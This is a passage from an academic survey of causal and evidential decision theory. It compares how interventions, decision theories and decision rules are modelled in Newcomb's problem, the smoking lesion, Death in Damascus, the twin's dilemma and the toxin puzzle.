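An agent who sees her choice as an intervention must think that the predictor cannot foresee it, since I is independent of B. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern concedes that this belief is unreasonable in Newcomb's problem. The predictor has a long record of success with people like her, and she has no reason to consider herself an exception.

According to Stern, a two-boxer could reply that a choice is genuine only if it is causally independent of the other factors in the model, and that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should be confident that she isn't making a genuine choice, but should choose as if she were. The reply is consistent, but it has a serious drawback, because the agent bases a million-dollar decision entirely on a case that she thinks almost certainly isn't hers.

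Schwarz, in the blog post *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, thinks the technical word "intervention" has misled people here. We naturally say that someone with a real choice is free to intervene, but in Meek and Glymour's sense an intervention requires a separate cause of the act, and there may be no such cause. Suppose that the agent's disposition fully determines what she does, and that the predictor errs only because her evidence about the disposition is imperfect. That is the common-cause model without I, in which A := C, all the noise is in B, and nothing can make A differ from C. (Huber's averaging also fails, because nobody with C = 0 takes one box and so there is no one to condition on.) Yet the agent still has a decision to make. Schwarz adds that robots face decisions too, and almost nobody thinks they have a will that escapes causation.

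Even where a separate cause exists, it may be the wrong kind of cause. Schwarz imagines that random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make her take one box. These fluctuations satisfy the technical definition because they are independent of her disposition. But conditioning on them would mean evaluating a twitch that she doesn't control and that doesn't respond to her beliefs or desires.

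The first difficulty matters less on Pearl's reading, because one can delete the equation for A even if nothing in the world could override it. But then the calculation no longer describes something the agent might be doing, so using it to guide her choice needs some other justification.

### An agent who is unsure

Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, argues that an agent can reasonably have an intermediate degree of confidence that she is intervening. According to Stern, one can fill in the details of Newcomb's problem so that the agent should regard intervening as impossible, or so that she should be unsure whether she is intervening, and both versions are genuine decision problems.

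An obvious way to handle an unsure agent is to average the two calculations. Let r be her credence that she is intervening:

```
One box:    r × (p × 1,000,000)         + (1 − r) × 990,000
Two boxes:  r × (p × 1,000,000 + 1,000) + (1 − r) × 11,000
```

The terms with p cancel. Two-boxing gains the agent $1,000 if she is intervening and loses her $979,000 if she isn't, so it is better only if r exceeds 979/980, or about 99.9%. Even if she is 99.8% sure that her choice is an intervention, she should take one box.

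A one-boxer may like that result, but the same method gives a worse one for the smoking lesion. In the population used earlier, smoking gains $1,000 for an agent who is intervening, while conditioning on the act makes smoking look $783,000 worse than abstaining for an agent who isn't. Under this method, she should smoke only if her probability that she is intervening exceeds 783/784. An agent who is 99.8% sure that the lesion doesn't influence her choice should therefore still abstain, even though smoking does her no harm.

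The reason is that the average is EDT applied to the five equations above. Anyone who conditions on A while unsure of I weights each value of I by its probability given A. The terms with p cancel only because the example assumes that both acts are equally good evidence of intervening. If two-boxers were more likely than one-boxers to be interveners, the choice would also depend on whether intervening was good news.

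Stern holds that "the most natural extension" of Meek and Glymour's framework to unsure agents fails. This extension is presumably the weighted average. Stern also objects that the original framework overlooks the distinct ways in which an agent can fail to intervene. The weighted average has the same defect, because it combines all of these ways in the single number 1 − r. Stern's replacement generalises a variant of Lewis's CDT from *Interventionist decision theory* (Stern, 2017).

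### When an intervention carries news

That earlier theory was motivated by a flaw that affects even an agent who is certain she is intervening. Independence in a causal model concerns objective probabilities, which she may not know. Schwarz works through an example that he credits to Stern. A smoker knows that smoking and cancer have a common cause and that her intervention affects neither that cause nor the cancer. She is evenly split between two hypotheses about the probabilities. On H1, an intervention to smoke has probability 90%, and so does cancer. On H2, each has probability 10%. The two are independent on either hypothesis.

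If she intervenes to smoke, that is evidence for H1, whose probability rises from 50% to 90%. Her probability of cancer becomes:

```
P(cancer | I = smoke)   = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%
P(cancer | I = refrain) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%
```

Meek and Glymour's rule therefore tells her to refrain, for the sake of a correlation that exists only in her beliefs. Stern's repair is to borrow Lewis's formula, with causal models, K, as the hypotheses to average over:

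```
choose the a that maximises Σ P(K) × E(U | do(A = a), K)
```

Now H1 and H2 keep their weights of one half, cancer has a probability of 50% either way, and she smokes.

Schwarz at first thought this made interventions unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is empty in one causal model and full in the other. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in each model, even if the agent conditions on the act itself rather than on an intervention. This approach is essentially the theory of Lewis and Skyrms.

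Schwarz changed his mind after a conversation with Stern. In a second post, *IDT again*, he notes that if a model makes it certain that the box is empty, its contents cannot vary with the prediction. The arrow from prediction to box then represents no dependence, and a standard axiom of causal modelling forbids such arrows. An agent who knows the predictor's success rate should therefore use a single model instead of averaging over several. The verdict again depends on whether her choice is an intervention, and Schwarz doubts that it can be, since she is confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever she decides. He concludes that Stern's theory, too, recommends acting on a spurious correlation. His doubt applies to interventions understood as events. With Pearl's do( ), a single model gives the calculation with constant p, and the agent takes both boxes.

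Stern later tried to save Meek and Glymour's original rule by restricting the probabilities that interventions can have. *The Chances of Choices* defends the view that a choice is fully one's own only if, just before one makes it, each option has the same objective chance of being chosen. Her intervention to smoke would then have a probability of 50% under both H1 and H2, so it would no longer be evidence for either. Stern doesn't insist that the view is true, and acknowledges the objection that genes, upbringing and personality already incline people towards an option before they decide.

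### Crystal balls and time travellers

Independence can also fail when the agent has evidence about the result of her choice. *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (Hitchcock 2015) extends Meek and Glymour's analysis to such "exotic" situations, including those with crystal balls or time travellers. Stern attributes to Hitchcock the more general view that a causal model should state explicitly one's assumptions about a decision problem and the question one is asking about it.

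Evidence about the past does not lead Meek and Glymour's rule to give bad advice. In one of Stern's examples, Muggsy lives on a planet where two genes each make people short. One also disposes people to smoke, and the other disposes them to get lung cancer. Muggsy knows that he is short and would find smoking unpleasant. If he abstains, he probably lacks the smoking gene, so the cancer gene is the likelier explanation of his height. EDT can therefore recommend smoking. An intervention to smoke gives no evidence about either gene, so Meek and Glymour's rule correctly recommends abstaining.

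Suppose that an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Stern stipulates that underweight babies do better if the cause is smoking than if it is a genetic condition. As an illustration, suppose the condition has a probability of 10%, and a baby is underweight if and only if it has the condition or its mother smokes. Given the oracle's prediction, the probability of the condition stays at 10% if she intervenes to smoke, but is 100% if she intervenes not to, because nothing else could then explain the baby's weight. Following Meek and Glymour's rule can thus lead her to take up smoking, though smoking cannot affect the baby's genes. Stern proposes a new way of updating on exotic evidence and replaces the interventionist conception of choice with one taken from the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

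Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, thinks CDT needs no such reform. He describes two presents under a tree, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. An oracle announces that the present on which you put a sticker will turn out to hold the toy. Santa has already packed the presents, so the sticker can't affect which one holds the toy, though you may be tempted to put it on your own. If the toy is in your sister's present, it would still be there if you put the sticker on yours, and the oracle would have announced something different. By the same reasoning, the pregnant woman should not smoke, because her choice can't change whether the baby has the genetic condition.

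Causal theorists disagree about some of these cases. Suppose smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle says your lungs will blacken. On Stern's reading, Lewis's theory then recommends smoking, because the harm is already settled. Jordan Howard Sobel's theory recommends abstaining, because the chance of cancer would be higher if you smoked, regardless of what will actually happen.

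### Ordinary actions and ordinary data

The difference between an action and an intervention also matters outside Newcomb's problem. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, imagine a writer with data on book sales. A causal model estimated from the data implies that setting the genre to romance would raise her sales. But "genre" in the data is the bookseller's classification, which she can influence only through what she writes. She could try to write a romance, but if she has always written science fiction, the result may be bad. She could also write an obvious science-fiction novel designed to fool the bookseller's algorithm into classifying it as a romance, but she can learn little from the model about how that would sell.

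She could justify treating her action as an intervention by assuming that sales respond to genre in her case as they do in the records, whatever she does. Johnston and colleagues prove that this amounts to treating old observations as interchangeable with experimental results, which is usually unreasonable. They prefer a weaker assumption, "precedent", which is that others in circumstances like hers have already done what she can do, and that the data include the consequences. She does not need to know which records match her case.

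Besides precedent, she needs a variable, such as the author's identity, that influences genre but gives no further information about sales once she knows the genre. She must also assume that this independence doesn't result from separate mechanisms that happen to cancel exactly. If these conditions hold, she may treat her action as an intervention on genre. Johnston and colleagues admit that the conditions are hard to check because they involve unobserved factors, and suggest testing the method against experiments.

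Oddly, the stronger assumption implies that an agent in Newcomb's problem should take one box. In the records, 99% of one-boxers found the million, and if the box's contents respond to her act as they did to everyone else's, she should expect the same result from taking one box. Causal theorists reject the assumption because they know, though not from the records, that the predictor moved first.

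### Death in Damascus

Yudkowsky and Soares object that setting the act discards things the agent knows. They adapt a story that Gibbard and Harper made popular among decision theorists. A man meets Death in Damascus, flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting, because Death's appointment was in Aleppo all along. In their version, Death predicts people's movements perfectly and writes in a book where to collect them. The agent knows this and has been told that Death is coming for her tomorrow. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to her, and fleeing costs $1,000. Let A = 1 if she stays in Damascus, B = 1 if Death will be there, and q be her probability that B = 1:

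```
E(U | do(A = 1)) = (1 − q) × 1,000,000
E(U | do(A = 0)) = q × 1,000,000 − 1,000
```

Because Death is always right, q must equal her probability of staying. If she expects to stay, q is high and fleeing looks better, but once she expects to flee, q is low and staying looks better. In Joyce's solution, she settles on the probabilities at which she is indifferent, 50.05% for Damascus and 49.95% for Aleppo. She then calculates that each option is worth $499,500, even though she is certain to die and has about an even chance of wasting $1,000 on the journey. An FDT agent stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000.

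She can now buy, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. If she lets it decide where she goes, she has a 50% chance of survival. In the CDT calculation, the coin is worth the average of the two lines above minus its price, or $499,499 whatever q is. The better of the two free options is always worth at least their average, $499,500, so she refuses the coin. She turns down a 50% chance of living to save a dollar, although she is sure she will die without the coin. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "wildly irrational" and note that the philosopher Arif Ahmed has raised similar concerns.

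They trace the mistake to deleting the equation, because the agent then imagines that a flawless predictor errs just this once. She doesn't believe this will happen, but she treats it as a real possibility in her calculation.

Gibbard and Harper accept the instability as a feature of the case. Whichever city she chooses, she will find Death there and wish she had chosen the other. Gallow gives causal theorists a more general defence, using two boxes with identical contents. Both hold $100 if a perfect predictor expected you to take the left one, and both hold $10 otherwise. Taking the left box shows that both hold $100, so an evidential theorist would pay up to $90 extra for it. A friend who could see inside would think the extra money wasted, because the right box holds the same amount. In Gallow's view, we are tempted to pay because we confuse control over what we may reasonably believe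 with control over the world.

This defence only partly succeeds when applied to the coin. A friend who had read Death's book would never recommend the coin, because going to the city the book doesn't name would save her for certain. But in Newcomb's problem the friend would recommend taking both boxes whatever the prediction was, whereas here the friend would tell her to stay or to flee depending on what the book said. The agent hasn't seen the book, and she knows that without the coin she will end up in the city it names.

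A causal theorist can do better by asking what the agent is setting. The refusal assumes that she chooses from one menu with three items: stay, flee, or pay and toss. Suppose instead that she first decides whether to buy the coin, knowing that if she refuses, she will choose a city in her usual predictable way. Let D = 1 if she buys it, let N_T be the result of the toss, and let Death's book record where she would go without it:

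```
A := N_T if D = 1, otherwise C
B := C
```

Under do(D = 0), the equation for A remains in place, A equals B and she dies. Under do(D = 1), she survives half the time. Under CDT, she should now buy the coin at any price up to about $500,000. This answers the objection for an agent who has to commit in advance, but not for one who has all three options available at once and will still refuse to pay $1 for the same coin.

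## Setting the decision theory

People who follow different decision theories act differently, so a modeller can represent the theory as a separate variable that causes the act. Sjölander does this to compare theories by what would happen if someone changed the theory people follow, rather than just their act on one occasion.

### Theories and beliefs in the equations

He adds two variables to the model. D is the decision theory an agent follows, and M is her own model of the world, meaning her beliefs about the equations she is part of. For the smoking lesion, with smoking harmless as before, this gives:

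```
L := f_L(N_L)
D := f_D(N_D)
M := f_M(D, N_M)
A := f_A(D, M, L, N_A)
C := f_C(L, N_C)
U := 1,000 × A + 1,000,000 × (1 − C)
```

An agent is still one setting of all the error terms, written n, but n now also determines which theory she follows and what she believes. D appears in the equation for M because a theory can affect which beliefs its followers work out carefully. For instance, a CDT agent may think harder about the effects of smoking.

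Philosophers usually say that the expectations in the two theories are the agent's own, but rarely distinguish them in the notation from the true ones. M makes the distinction explicit. In the definitions below, "; m" means "according to beliefs m":

```
If D = EDT and M = m:  A := the a that maximises E(U | A = a; m)
If D = CDT and M = m:  A := the a that maximises E(U | do(A = a); m)
```

### A score for each theory

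It would be unfair to rank the theories by E(U | A = a) or by E(U | do(A = a)), since each is what one of the contestants maximises. These formulas also grade acts and not theories. Sjölander takes the viewpoint of a legislator or public official who can influence how people decide, perhaps through education, and who wants the highest average utility. A theory's score is then:

```
E(U | do(D = d))
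```

When D is set to d for everyone, people form their beliefs and act as theory d prescribes, and the score is the average result. In the population from the earlier lesion example, everyone smokes under CDT, which scores 501,000, while everyone refrains under EDT, which scores 500,000.

This ranking holds more generally under two assumptions. The first is that followers of each theory have true beliefs about the quantity their theory tells them to maximise, though they may be wrong about everything else. The second is that the theory affects utility only through the act, which would be false if following CDT made people so introspective that they became unhappy whatever they did.

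Sjölander's first theorem requires only the assumption about beliefs. It states that all EDT followers choose the same act as each other, as do all CDT followers, because everyone following a given theory maximises the same population average. His second theorem requires both assumptions and states that CDT scores at least as well as any theory that makes everyone act alike, including EDT. If a theory makes everyone perform a and affects utility in no other way, its score is E(U | do(A = a)), and CDT followers choose the a that maximises this score.

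The assumption about beliefs is strange for EDT, because the true value of E(U | A = a) depends on who performs a, and the official's policy changes who does. Sjölander acknowledges "a touch of circularity" and replies that the belief comes first and causes the act, and that reality may then turn out to match the belief. It does not match in the lesion example, where the agents refrain because refrainers average 892,000, but once everybody refrains, their average is 500,000.

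### Personal decision theory

EDT and CDT, so defined, both use population averages, but an agent might care more about what would happen to her. Sjölander therefore proposes personal decision theory (PDT), the rule that one should maximise one's own expected utility under each act. If U(a, n) is the utility agent n would get if someone set her act to a, the definition is:

```
If D = PDT and M = m:  A := the a that maximises E(U(a, n) | n; m)
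```

The error terms determine everything about an agent, so U(a, n) is a single number, which a PDT agent with true beliefs knows for certain. The third theorem states that, under both assumptions, PDT scores at least as well as any other theory. This is because PDT gives each agent the best result she can get, so no other way of assigning acts can have a higher average.

Suppose that 60% of people do well only if they smoke and 40% only if they don't, and that doing well is worth 1 and doing badly 0. CDT makes everyone smoke, which gives an average of 0.6, while PDT makes each person do what suits her, which gives an average of 1.

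Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, similarly contrast a drug that does nothing with one that saves 10% of the population and kills another 10%. Both drugs have an average effect of zero, so a policy-maker may regard them as equivalent, but patients who knew which group they were in would not.

But patients seldom know how they would respond to treatment. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, consider a treatment that raises the recovery rate from 21% to 49%. Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so even a perfect trial can establish only that the treatment harms between 0% and 21% of patients. If every patient followed PDT with true beliefs, the recovery rate would be somewhere between 49% and 70%. Dawid and Senn recommend choosing the option with the best average outcome among patients with the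 same known characteristics, which here means treating everyone, for a recovery rate of 49%. They call it "just pointless" to imagine what one could do with more information.

PDT's advantage in the theorem thus comes from what its followers know. A CDT agent who knew her own error terms and averaged only over people exactly like herself would do equally well.

Sjölander also argues that distinguishing causal from evidential utility makes little sense for a single agent. By consistency, an act the agent performs has the same result whether she chose it or someone imposed it. If she had correct expectations for both choosing the act and having it imposed, both would equal U(a, n).

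This works only for the act she will perform. The woman with N_L = 0.3, N_A = 0.7 and N_C = 0.4 in the original lesion model smokes, and nobody with those error terms refrains. Her utility conditional on refraining is therefore undefined, while her utility under do(A = 0) is 0. PDT needs the intervention to compare two acts, so it is a causal theory.

### The equations for Newcomb's problem

Let G be everything about the agent, other than her decision theory, that the predictor uses, such as her age, sex and education. With A = 1 for one-boxing and B = 1 for a prediction of one-boxing, Sjölander's model is:

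```
G := f_G(N_G)
D := f_D(G, N_D)
M := f_M(G, D, N_M)
B := f_B(G, D, N_B)
A := f_A(D, M, G, N_A)
U := 1,000,000 × B + 1,000 × (1 − A)
```

G has arrows to D and M because a philosophy degree, for example, may change how people decide and what they believe. The arrow from G to B represents the predictor's use of such facts. D and M have arrows to A because an agent applies her theory to her beliefs, and the direct arrow from G to A covers people who follow none of these theories. Utility depends only on A and B because they determine the payout.

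There is no arrow from A to B, because the prediction comes first, and none from B to A, because the agent doesn't know the prediction.

The arrow from D to B matters most. It represents the predictor's ability to detect the agent's theory itself, for example from its effects on eye movements, body language or neural activity. A predictor with this ability can adjust its prediction if someone changes the theory, but one who relies on G alone cannot, because the agent's age and education stay the same.

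This arrow also violates the assumption that D affects utility only through the act, because D now affects the money in the box. The theorems that favour CDT and PDT therefore don't apply, and one has to calculate the scores.

### The threshold of one in a thousand

CDT followers take both boxes, as before, and so do PDT followers, since B is fixed for each of them. A PDT follower with true beliefs knows what the opaque box contains. She does not face Newcomb's problem by Neal's standards, because he requires that nothing a participant knows should affect the probability she assigns, given her choice, to the prediction being correct.

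EDT followers take one box if the million is sufficiently more common among one-boxers:

```
P(B = 1 | A = 1) − P(B = 1 | A = 0) > 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001
```

With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the difference is 0.98, so they take one box. The scores are then:

```
E(U | do(D = EDT)) = 1,000,000 × P(B = 1 | do(D = EDT))
E(U | do(D = CDT)) = 1,000,000 × P(B = 1 | do(D = CDT)) + 1,000
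```

Let Δ be the amount by which switching people from EDT to CDT raises the chance of a two-boxing prediction, or equivalently lowers the chance that the box is full:

```
Δ = P(B = 1 | do(D = EDT)) − P(B = 1 | do(D = CDT))

E(U | do(D = CDT)) − E(U | do(D = EDT)) = 1,000 − 1,000,000 × Δ
```

CDT therefore beats EDT exactly when Δ is below 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. The percentages in this table are chosen to illustrate different values of Δ.

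| Δ | Box full under EDT | Box full under CDT | EDT's score | CDT's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.001 | 50.05% | 49.95% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.98 | 99% | 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

At Δ = 0.98, EDT is ahead by $979,000. It would still be ahead if changing people's decision theory changed the prediction for only 2 people in 1,000.

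Both conditions use the threshold 0.001, but an EDT agent applies it to the correlation between acts and predictions in the records, while the official applies it to Δ, the effect of the theory on the prediction. Suppose that G alone determines both act and prediction, apart from 1% noise, and that half the population takes one box. The correlation is 0.98, but Δ is 0. If the official makes everybody follow EDT, everyone takes one box, half the boxes are still empty, and the average person is $1,000 poorer than under CDT.

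Which case is more realistic depends on how the predictor works. Neal expects much of a predictor's skill to come from predicting, perhaps only implicitly, what decision method each participant will use. But a predictor who does this by sorting people into categories relies on G, and would still classify a philosophy student who has just converted to EDT as a philosophy student. A predictor who simulates the student's thoughts would notice the conversion, and Δ would be close to 1.

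To extend the result beyond these theories, Sjölander assumes that if two theories make everyone perform the same act, they lead to the same chance of a two-boxing prediction. CDT and PDT then score the same, and so do all theories that always one-box. The assumption could fail if CDT followers were harder to predict than PDT followers. The assumption also means that the official might as well set the decision rule directly, rather than a theory.

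An appendix considers theories that randomise. If a theory makes people two-box with probability p, and q(p) is the resulting chance of a two-boxing prediction, its score is:

```
1,000 × p + 1,000,000 × (1 − q(p))
```

Always two-boxing is best if the slope of q with respect to p is below 0.001 throughout, and always one-boxing is best if it is above 0.001 throughout. If the slope starts below 0.001 and later exceeds it, the best theory mixes the two acts. For example, a predictor might identify the act each person is more likely to perform, with 99% accuracy. People who two-box with probability 49% would then average $990,490, $490 more than if they always one-boxed. Randomising doesn't help in Nozick's original version, as Neal notes, because the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who does it.

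### The official's question and the agent's

A causal theorist can accept this arithmetic and still take both boxes. At Δ = 0.98, EDT's followers find an average of $980,000 more in the opaque box but leave $1,000 behind, for a net lead of $979,000. The contents of the opaque box are already fixed when they choose, so their choice affects only whether they get the $1,000.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis replies to one-boxers, as Joyce does, that the riches were "reserved for the irrational". A fictional two-boxer in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* turns this reply into a rule for fair comparisons. She asks how a one-boxer would have done with the boxes that a two-boxer faces, and the one-boxer would always have got $1,000 less. Sjölander's score doesn't equalise opportunities in this way. It counts every million that the predictor puts out because people follow a theory in that theory's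 favour. This is right for an official but at best controversial as a test of rational choice.

Lewis did not think his reply should convince one-boxers. He tried to imagine a predictor who instead rewards whatever choice is irrational according to EDT, and found the story contradictory. As soon as the agent believes that a certain choice goes with a million, EDT recommends that choice. An EDT agent can therefore never expect the irrational choice to make people rich, whereas a CDT agent can, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

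A predictor could still leave the box empty for anyone who follows EDT, whatever they choose. EDT would then score badly, but only because the predictor penalises people for following it. Sjölander excludes such cases by assuming that theories that recommend the same act lead to the same predictions. This assumption matches Yudkowsky and Soares's view of when a predictor's payments are fair.

The model also has a single D for the whole episode, although Neal stresses that participants have ample time to reconsider after the predictor has filled the boxes. One could split D into the theory the agent follows when the predictor examines her, D₁, and the theory she follows when she chooses, D₂:

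```
B := f_B(G, D₁, N_B)
A := f_A(D₂, M, G, N_A)
```

Teaching people EDT at school sets both variables and gains each of them $979,000. Converting a person to EDT when she is already in front of the boxes sets only D₂ and costs her $1,000. People would do best by following EDT during the examination and CDT afterwards, for an average of $991,000, but a predictor who could foresee the switch would leave the box empty. By the time a person is deciding what to do, the examination is over, so the official's calculation gives her no reason to one-box. Defenders of FDT reply that she is determining what her procedure outputs, which is a different intervention from changing the procedure.

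### Moving one prisoner or both

Sjölander assumes that agents act independently of one another and leaves interactions to future research. The twin's dilemma shows why this matters. The following extension is an illustration and does not come from his paper. Let D_A and D_B be the theories of the agent and her twin, and let C be their shared upbringing:

```
D_A := f_D(C, N_DA)
D_B := f_D(C, N_DB)
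A   := 1 if D_A is a cooperating theory, otherwise 0
B   := 1 if D_B is a cooperating theory, otherwise 0
U_A := 1,000,000 × B + 1,000 × (1 − A)
U_B := 1,000,000 × A + 1,000 × (1 − B)
```

Both twins start with a defecting theory, and an official can move one or both of them to a cooperating theory.

| Whom the official moves | Agent gets | Twin gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| The agent only | $0 | $1,001,000 |
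| Both | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Moving both twins takes each from $1,000 to $1,000,000. Moving only the agent costs her $1,000, yet it raises the average from $1,000 to $500,500. An official who could reach only one prisoner should therefore still do it, against that prisoner's interests. (This supposes that the agent cooperates regardless. An EDT agent who knew that her twin was still going to defect would defect too.)

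Epidemiologists use the term "interference" when one person's treatment can affect another's outcome, as with vaccination. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2014), in *Causal Diagrams for Interference*, explain that the outcome of treating a person is then not well defined until one specifies who else is treated, and that the causal diagram must show the whole group. They distinguish the unit-level effect of changing one person's treatment while everyone else's stays fixed from the spillover effect of changing the others' treatment while that person's stays fixed. For each twin, the unit-level effect of a cooperating theory is −$1,000 and the spillover effect is +$1,000,000. Together they make up the $999,000 she gains when both twins adopt the cooperating theory.

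Policy-makers need both figures. *Policy-relevant causal effect estimation using instrumental variables with interference* (2025) warns that a treatment can benefit its recipients but still fail as a programme because it harms their peers. The reverse is true of the twins, whose programme succeeds even though each participant would do better to drop out.

When agents are independent, setting D for one randomly chosen person has the same expected effect on that person as setting it for everyone, so E(U | do(D = d)) applies to both interventions. For the twins, the expected values of U under the two interventions differ by $1,000,000.

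They can also differ in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor sorts people into categories and keeps updating its records of what each category does. A philosophy student who converts to EDT alone does not change the prediction about her, and loses $1,000. If all philosophy students convert, the first few lose $1,000 each, but the records change and later students find the million. Δ is zero for a single convert and close to 1 for the later students in a mass conversion, even though no student's theory affects the prediction about herself.

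## Setting the decision rule

A predictor can predict whether someone will take one box from her decision rule, which maps what she may observe to what she does, without knowing which decision theory she follows. The rule comes between the theory and the act in the causal chain, and a modeller can represent it as a separate variable.

### A mechanism for every variable

MacDermott and colleagues do this with mechanised causal graphs, which have two layers. The lower layer contains the ordinary variables, such as the act, the prediction and the winnings. Each of these has exactly one parent in the upper layer, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its ordinary causes. In the equations so far, a fixed function on the right-hand side determined this. Once the function is a variable, it can have causes and effects, and a modeller can intervene on it.

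The mechanism of a decision is the decision rule. An agent in Newcomb's problem sees nothing that depends on the prediction, so unless she randomises she has only two rules to choose from: "take one box" (R_A = 1) and "take both" (R_A = 0). Let M_B be the mechanism of the prediction, which here is simply the probability that the predictor expects one-boxing, and let N_B be a random number between 0 and 1:

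```
R_A := N_R
M_B := 0.99 if R_A = 1, otherwise 0.01
A   := R_A
B   := 1 if N_B < M_B, otherwise 0
U   := 1,000,000 × B + 1,000 × (1 − A)
```

The model no longer needs the upbringing C to explain why act and prediction match. The rule now explains the match, because the predictor has studied the agent and would have expected something else of an agent with a different rule. The arrow from R_A to M_B represents ordinary physical causation, and a brain scan or a long acquaintance would be enough to produce it.

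Setting the act deletes the line A := R_A and leaves the prediction alone, so two-boxing wins by $1,000 as before. Setting the rule leaves that line in place, and both A and B follow the new value:

```
E(U | do(R_A = 1)) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0     = 990,000
E(U | do(R_A = 0)) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000
```

An EDT agent gets the same two figures by conditioning on her act, since the act reveals the rule. But setting the rule differs from EDT in the smoking lesion case. If the lesion affects smoking by giving people a rule of smoking, then do(R_A = 0) replaces the equation for the rule but leaves the lesion unchanged, so the agent loses the pleasure of smoking without reducing her risk of cancer. Someone who evaluates rules by intervention therefore takes one box and smokes, a combination that neither EDT nor CDT recommends.

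A researcher could check the figures by experiment. MacDermott and colleagues describe estimating the effect of an act by assigning acts at random to people who face the problem. The assignment must come from outside, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. To estimate the effect of a rule, she assigns rules instead. Suppose each arm of each trial has 500 people. If she assigns acts after the boxes are filled, and half the opaque boxes hold the million, one-boxers average $500,000 and two-boxers $501,000. If she assigns rules before the predictor examines anyone, about 495 of the one-boxers find the million, compared with about 5 of the two-boxers. Both trials are sound, but they measure different effects. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) similarly describes the dispute over Newcomb's problem as a disagreement about whether acts or decision theories are the independent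 variable.

### One twin's rule

The method that earns $990,000 from the predictor earns nothing extra from a twin. On the physical reading of the twin's dilemma, setting the agent's rule leaves her twin's rule unchanged. If p is the probability that the twin's rule is to cooperate, the agent calculates:

```
E(U | do(R_A = 1)) = p × 1,000,000
E(U | do(R_A = 0)) = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000
```

She defects, as she would if she set only her act. Her twin also defects, and each gets $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that choosing a rule instead of an act "is not enough" for cooperation here. The intervention has to be logical, so that it changes what the code does wherever it runs. An EDT agent can cooperate without a logical intervention, by conditioning instead.

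Newcomb's problem is therefore poor evidence for logical variables, although people often use it to introduce them. Physical causation is enough to justify taking one box if the agent sets her rule and the predictor responds to it. The twin's dilemma is the better test because the twin does not respond to the agent.

It matters that the opponent is a twin rather than an observer. *Decision theory*, an early post on the forum LessWrong, considers agents who choose by imagining changes to their own "innards", the physical circuitry between their senses and their acts. Such an agent cooperates if her innards physically cause the other party to cooperate, for instance because he has scanned her brain and will do whatever she does, but not if he merely happens to run the same algorithm. Physical causation could also produce cooperation through the twins' shared source code, since a programmer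 who rewrote the file before anyone copied it would make both twins cooperate and each would get $1,000,000. But the programmer makes that change, whereas the agent is running a program that already exists and that she may have read.

The post distinguishes three places where an agent might intervene: the act, the innards and the output of an algorithm. The innards correspond closely to the decision rule on its physical reading. Adding the smoking lesion gives a classification of problems as well as theories. (The last row assumes that the predictor simulates the agent.)

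| What the agent sets | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Twin's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her act | two boxes | smoke | defect |
| Her own rule, before the other party responds to it | one box | smoke | defect |
| The output of the function she computes | one box | smoke | cooperate |

All three problems have the same payoffs and differ only in where the correlation comes from. In Newcomb's problem, it comes from the agent's own rule; in the lesion problem, from a cause that none of these interventions affects; and in the twin's dilemma, from a program that exists in two places. EDT doesn't match any row of the table, since it recommends one-boxing, refraining and cooperating.

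A pluralist declines to choose a row of the table. On this view, "which act is best?" and "which rule is best?" are separate questions with separate answers, and the best rule may not always produce the best act. Similarly, a moral philosopher may approve of a person's character and still condemn something she does because of it. Pluralism explains well why both sides seem right about Newcomb's problem, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide whether to take one box or both.

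### Spohn's case for one box

Causal theorists usually insist on the first row. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argued that they should move to the second row and could do so while keeping their theory. He had been a two-boxer since 1976 and had accepted the standard excuse that the predictor rewards irrationality, but that excuse had come to sound "self-pitying" to him.

Spohn proposes that an agent's model of her situation may include her own deciding. A decision situation, written A*, causes the act. It is the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. A* is more than a rule because it includes the reasons behind the intention, but it occupies the same position in the equations as a rule does. Spohn calls diagrams that contain A* reflexive.

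He introduces the idea with the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. One evening a scientist offers a woman $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours and do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks her intention at midnight, and the payment depends on the scan alone, so she need not actually drink. The difficulty is that at noon she will have no reason to drink, and she knows this in advance, so it seems that she cannot honestly form the intention. Let B = 1 if the scanner finds the intention, and suppose that the illness is as bad as losing $1,000. If she makes up her mind before midnight, the equations are:

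```
A := A*
B := A*
U := 10,000 × B − 1,000 × A
```

Setting A* to 1 is worth $9,000 and setting it to 0 is worth nothing, so she decides to drink, and at noon she drinks. If she makes up her mind only at noon, B no longer depends on A*, and abstaining is better by $1,000. Spohn thinks the scientist asked for the early decision. Being decided, in his sense, includes refusing to reconsider. He grants that people change their minds, like a fiancée who sincerely promises to marry and two weeks later sincerely refuses. But he holds that people cannot foresee their own changes of mind, because someone who expects to decide again later has not yet decided.

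Spohn gives Newcomb's problem the same equations, apart from the payoffs and the noise. The decision situation causes the act and also influences the prediction, so the agent should decide to take one box. He contrasts this with a diagram by Ellery Eells, in which some unknown factor X shapes both the prediction and the decision situation:

```
A* := f(X, N_A)
A  := A*
B  := g(X, N_B)
```

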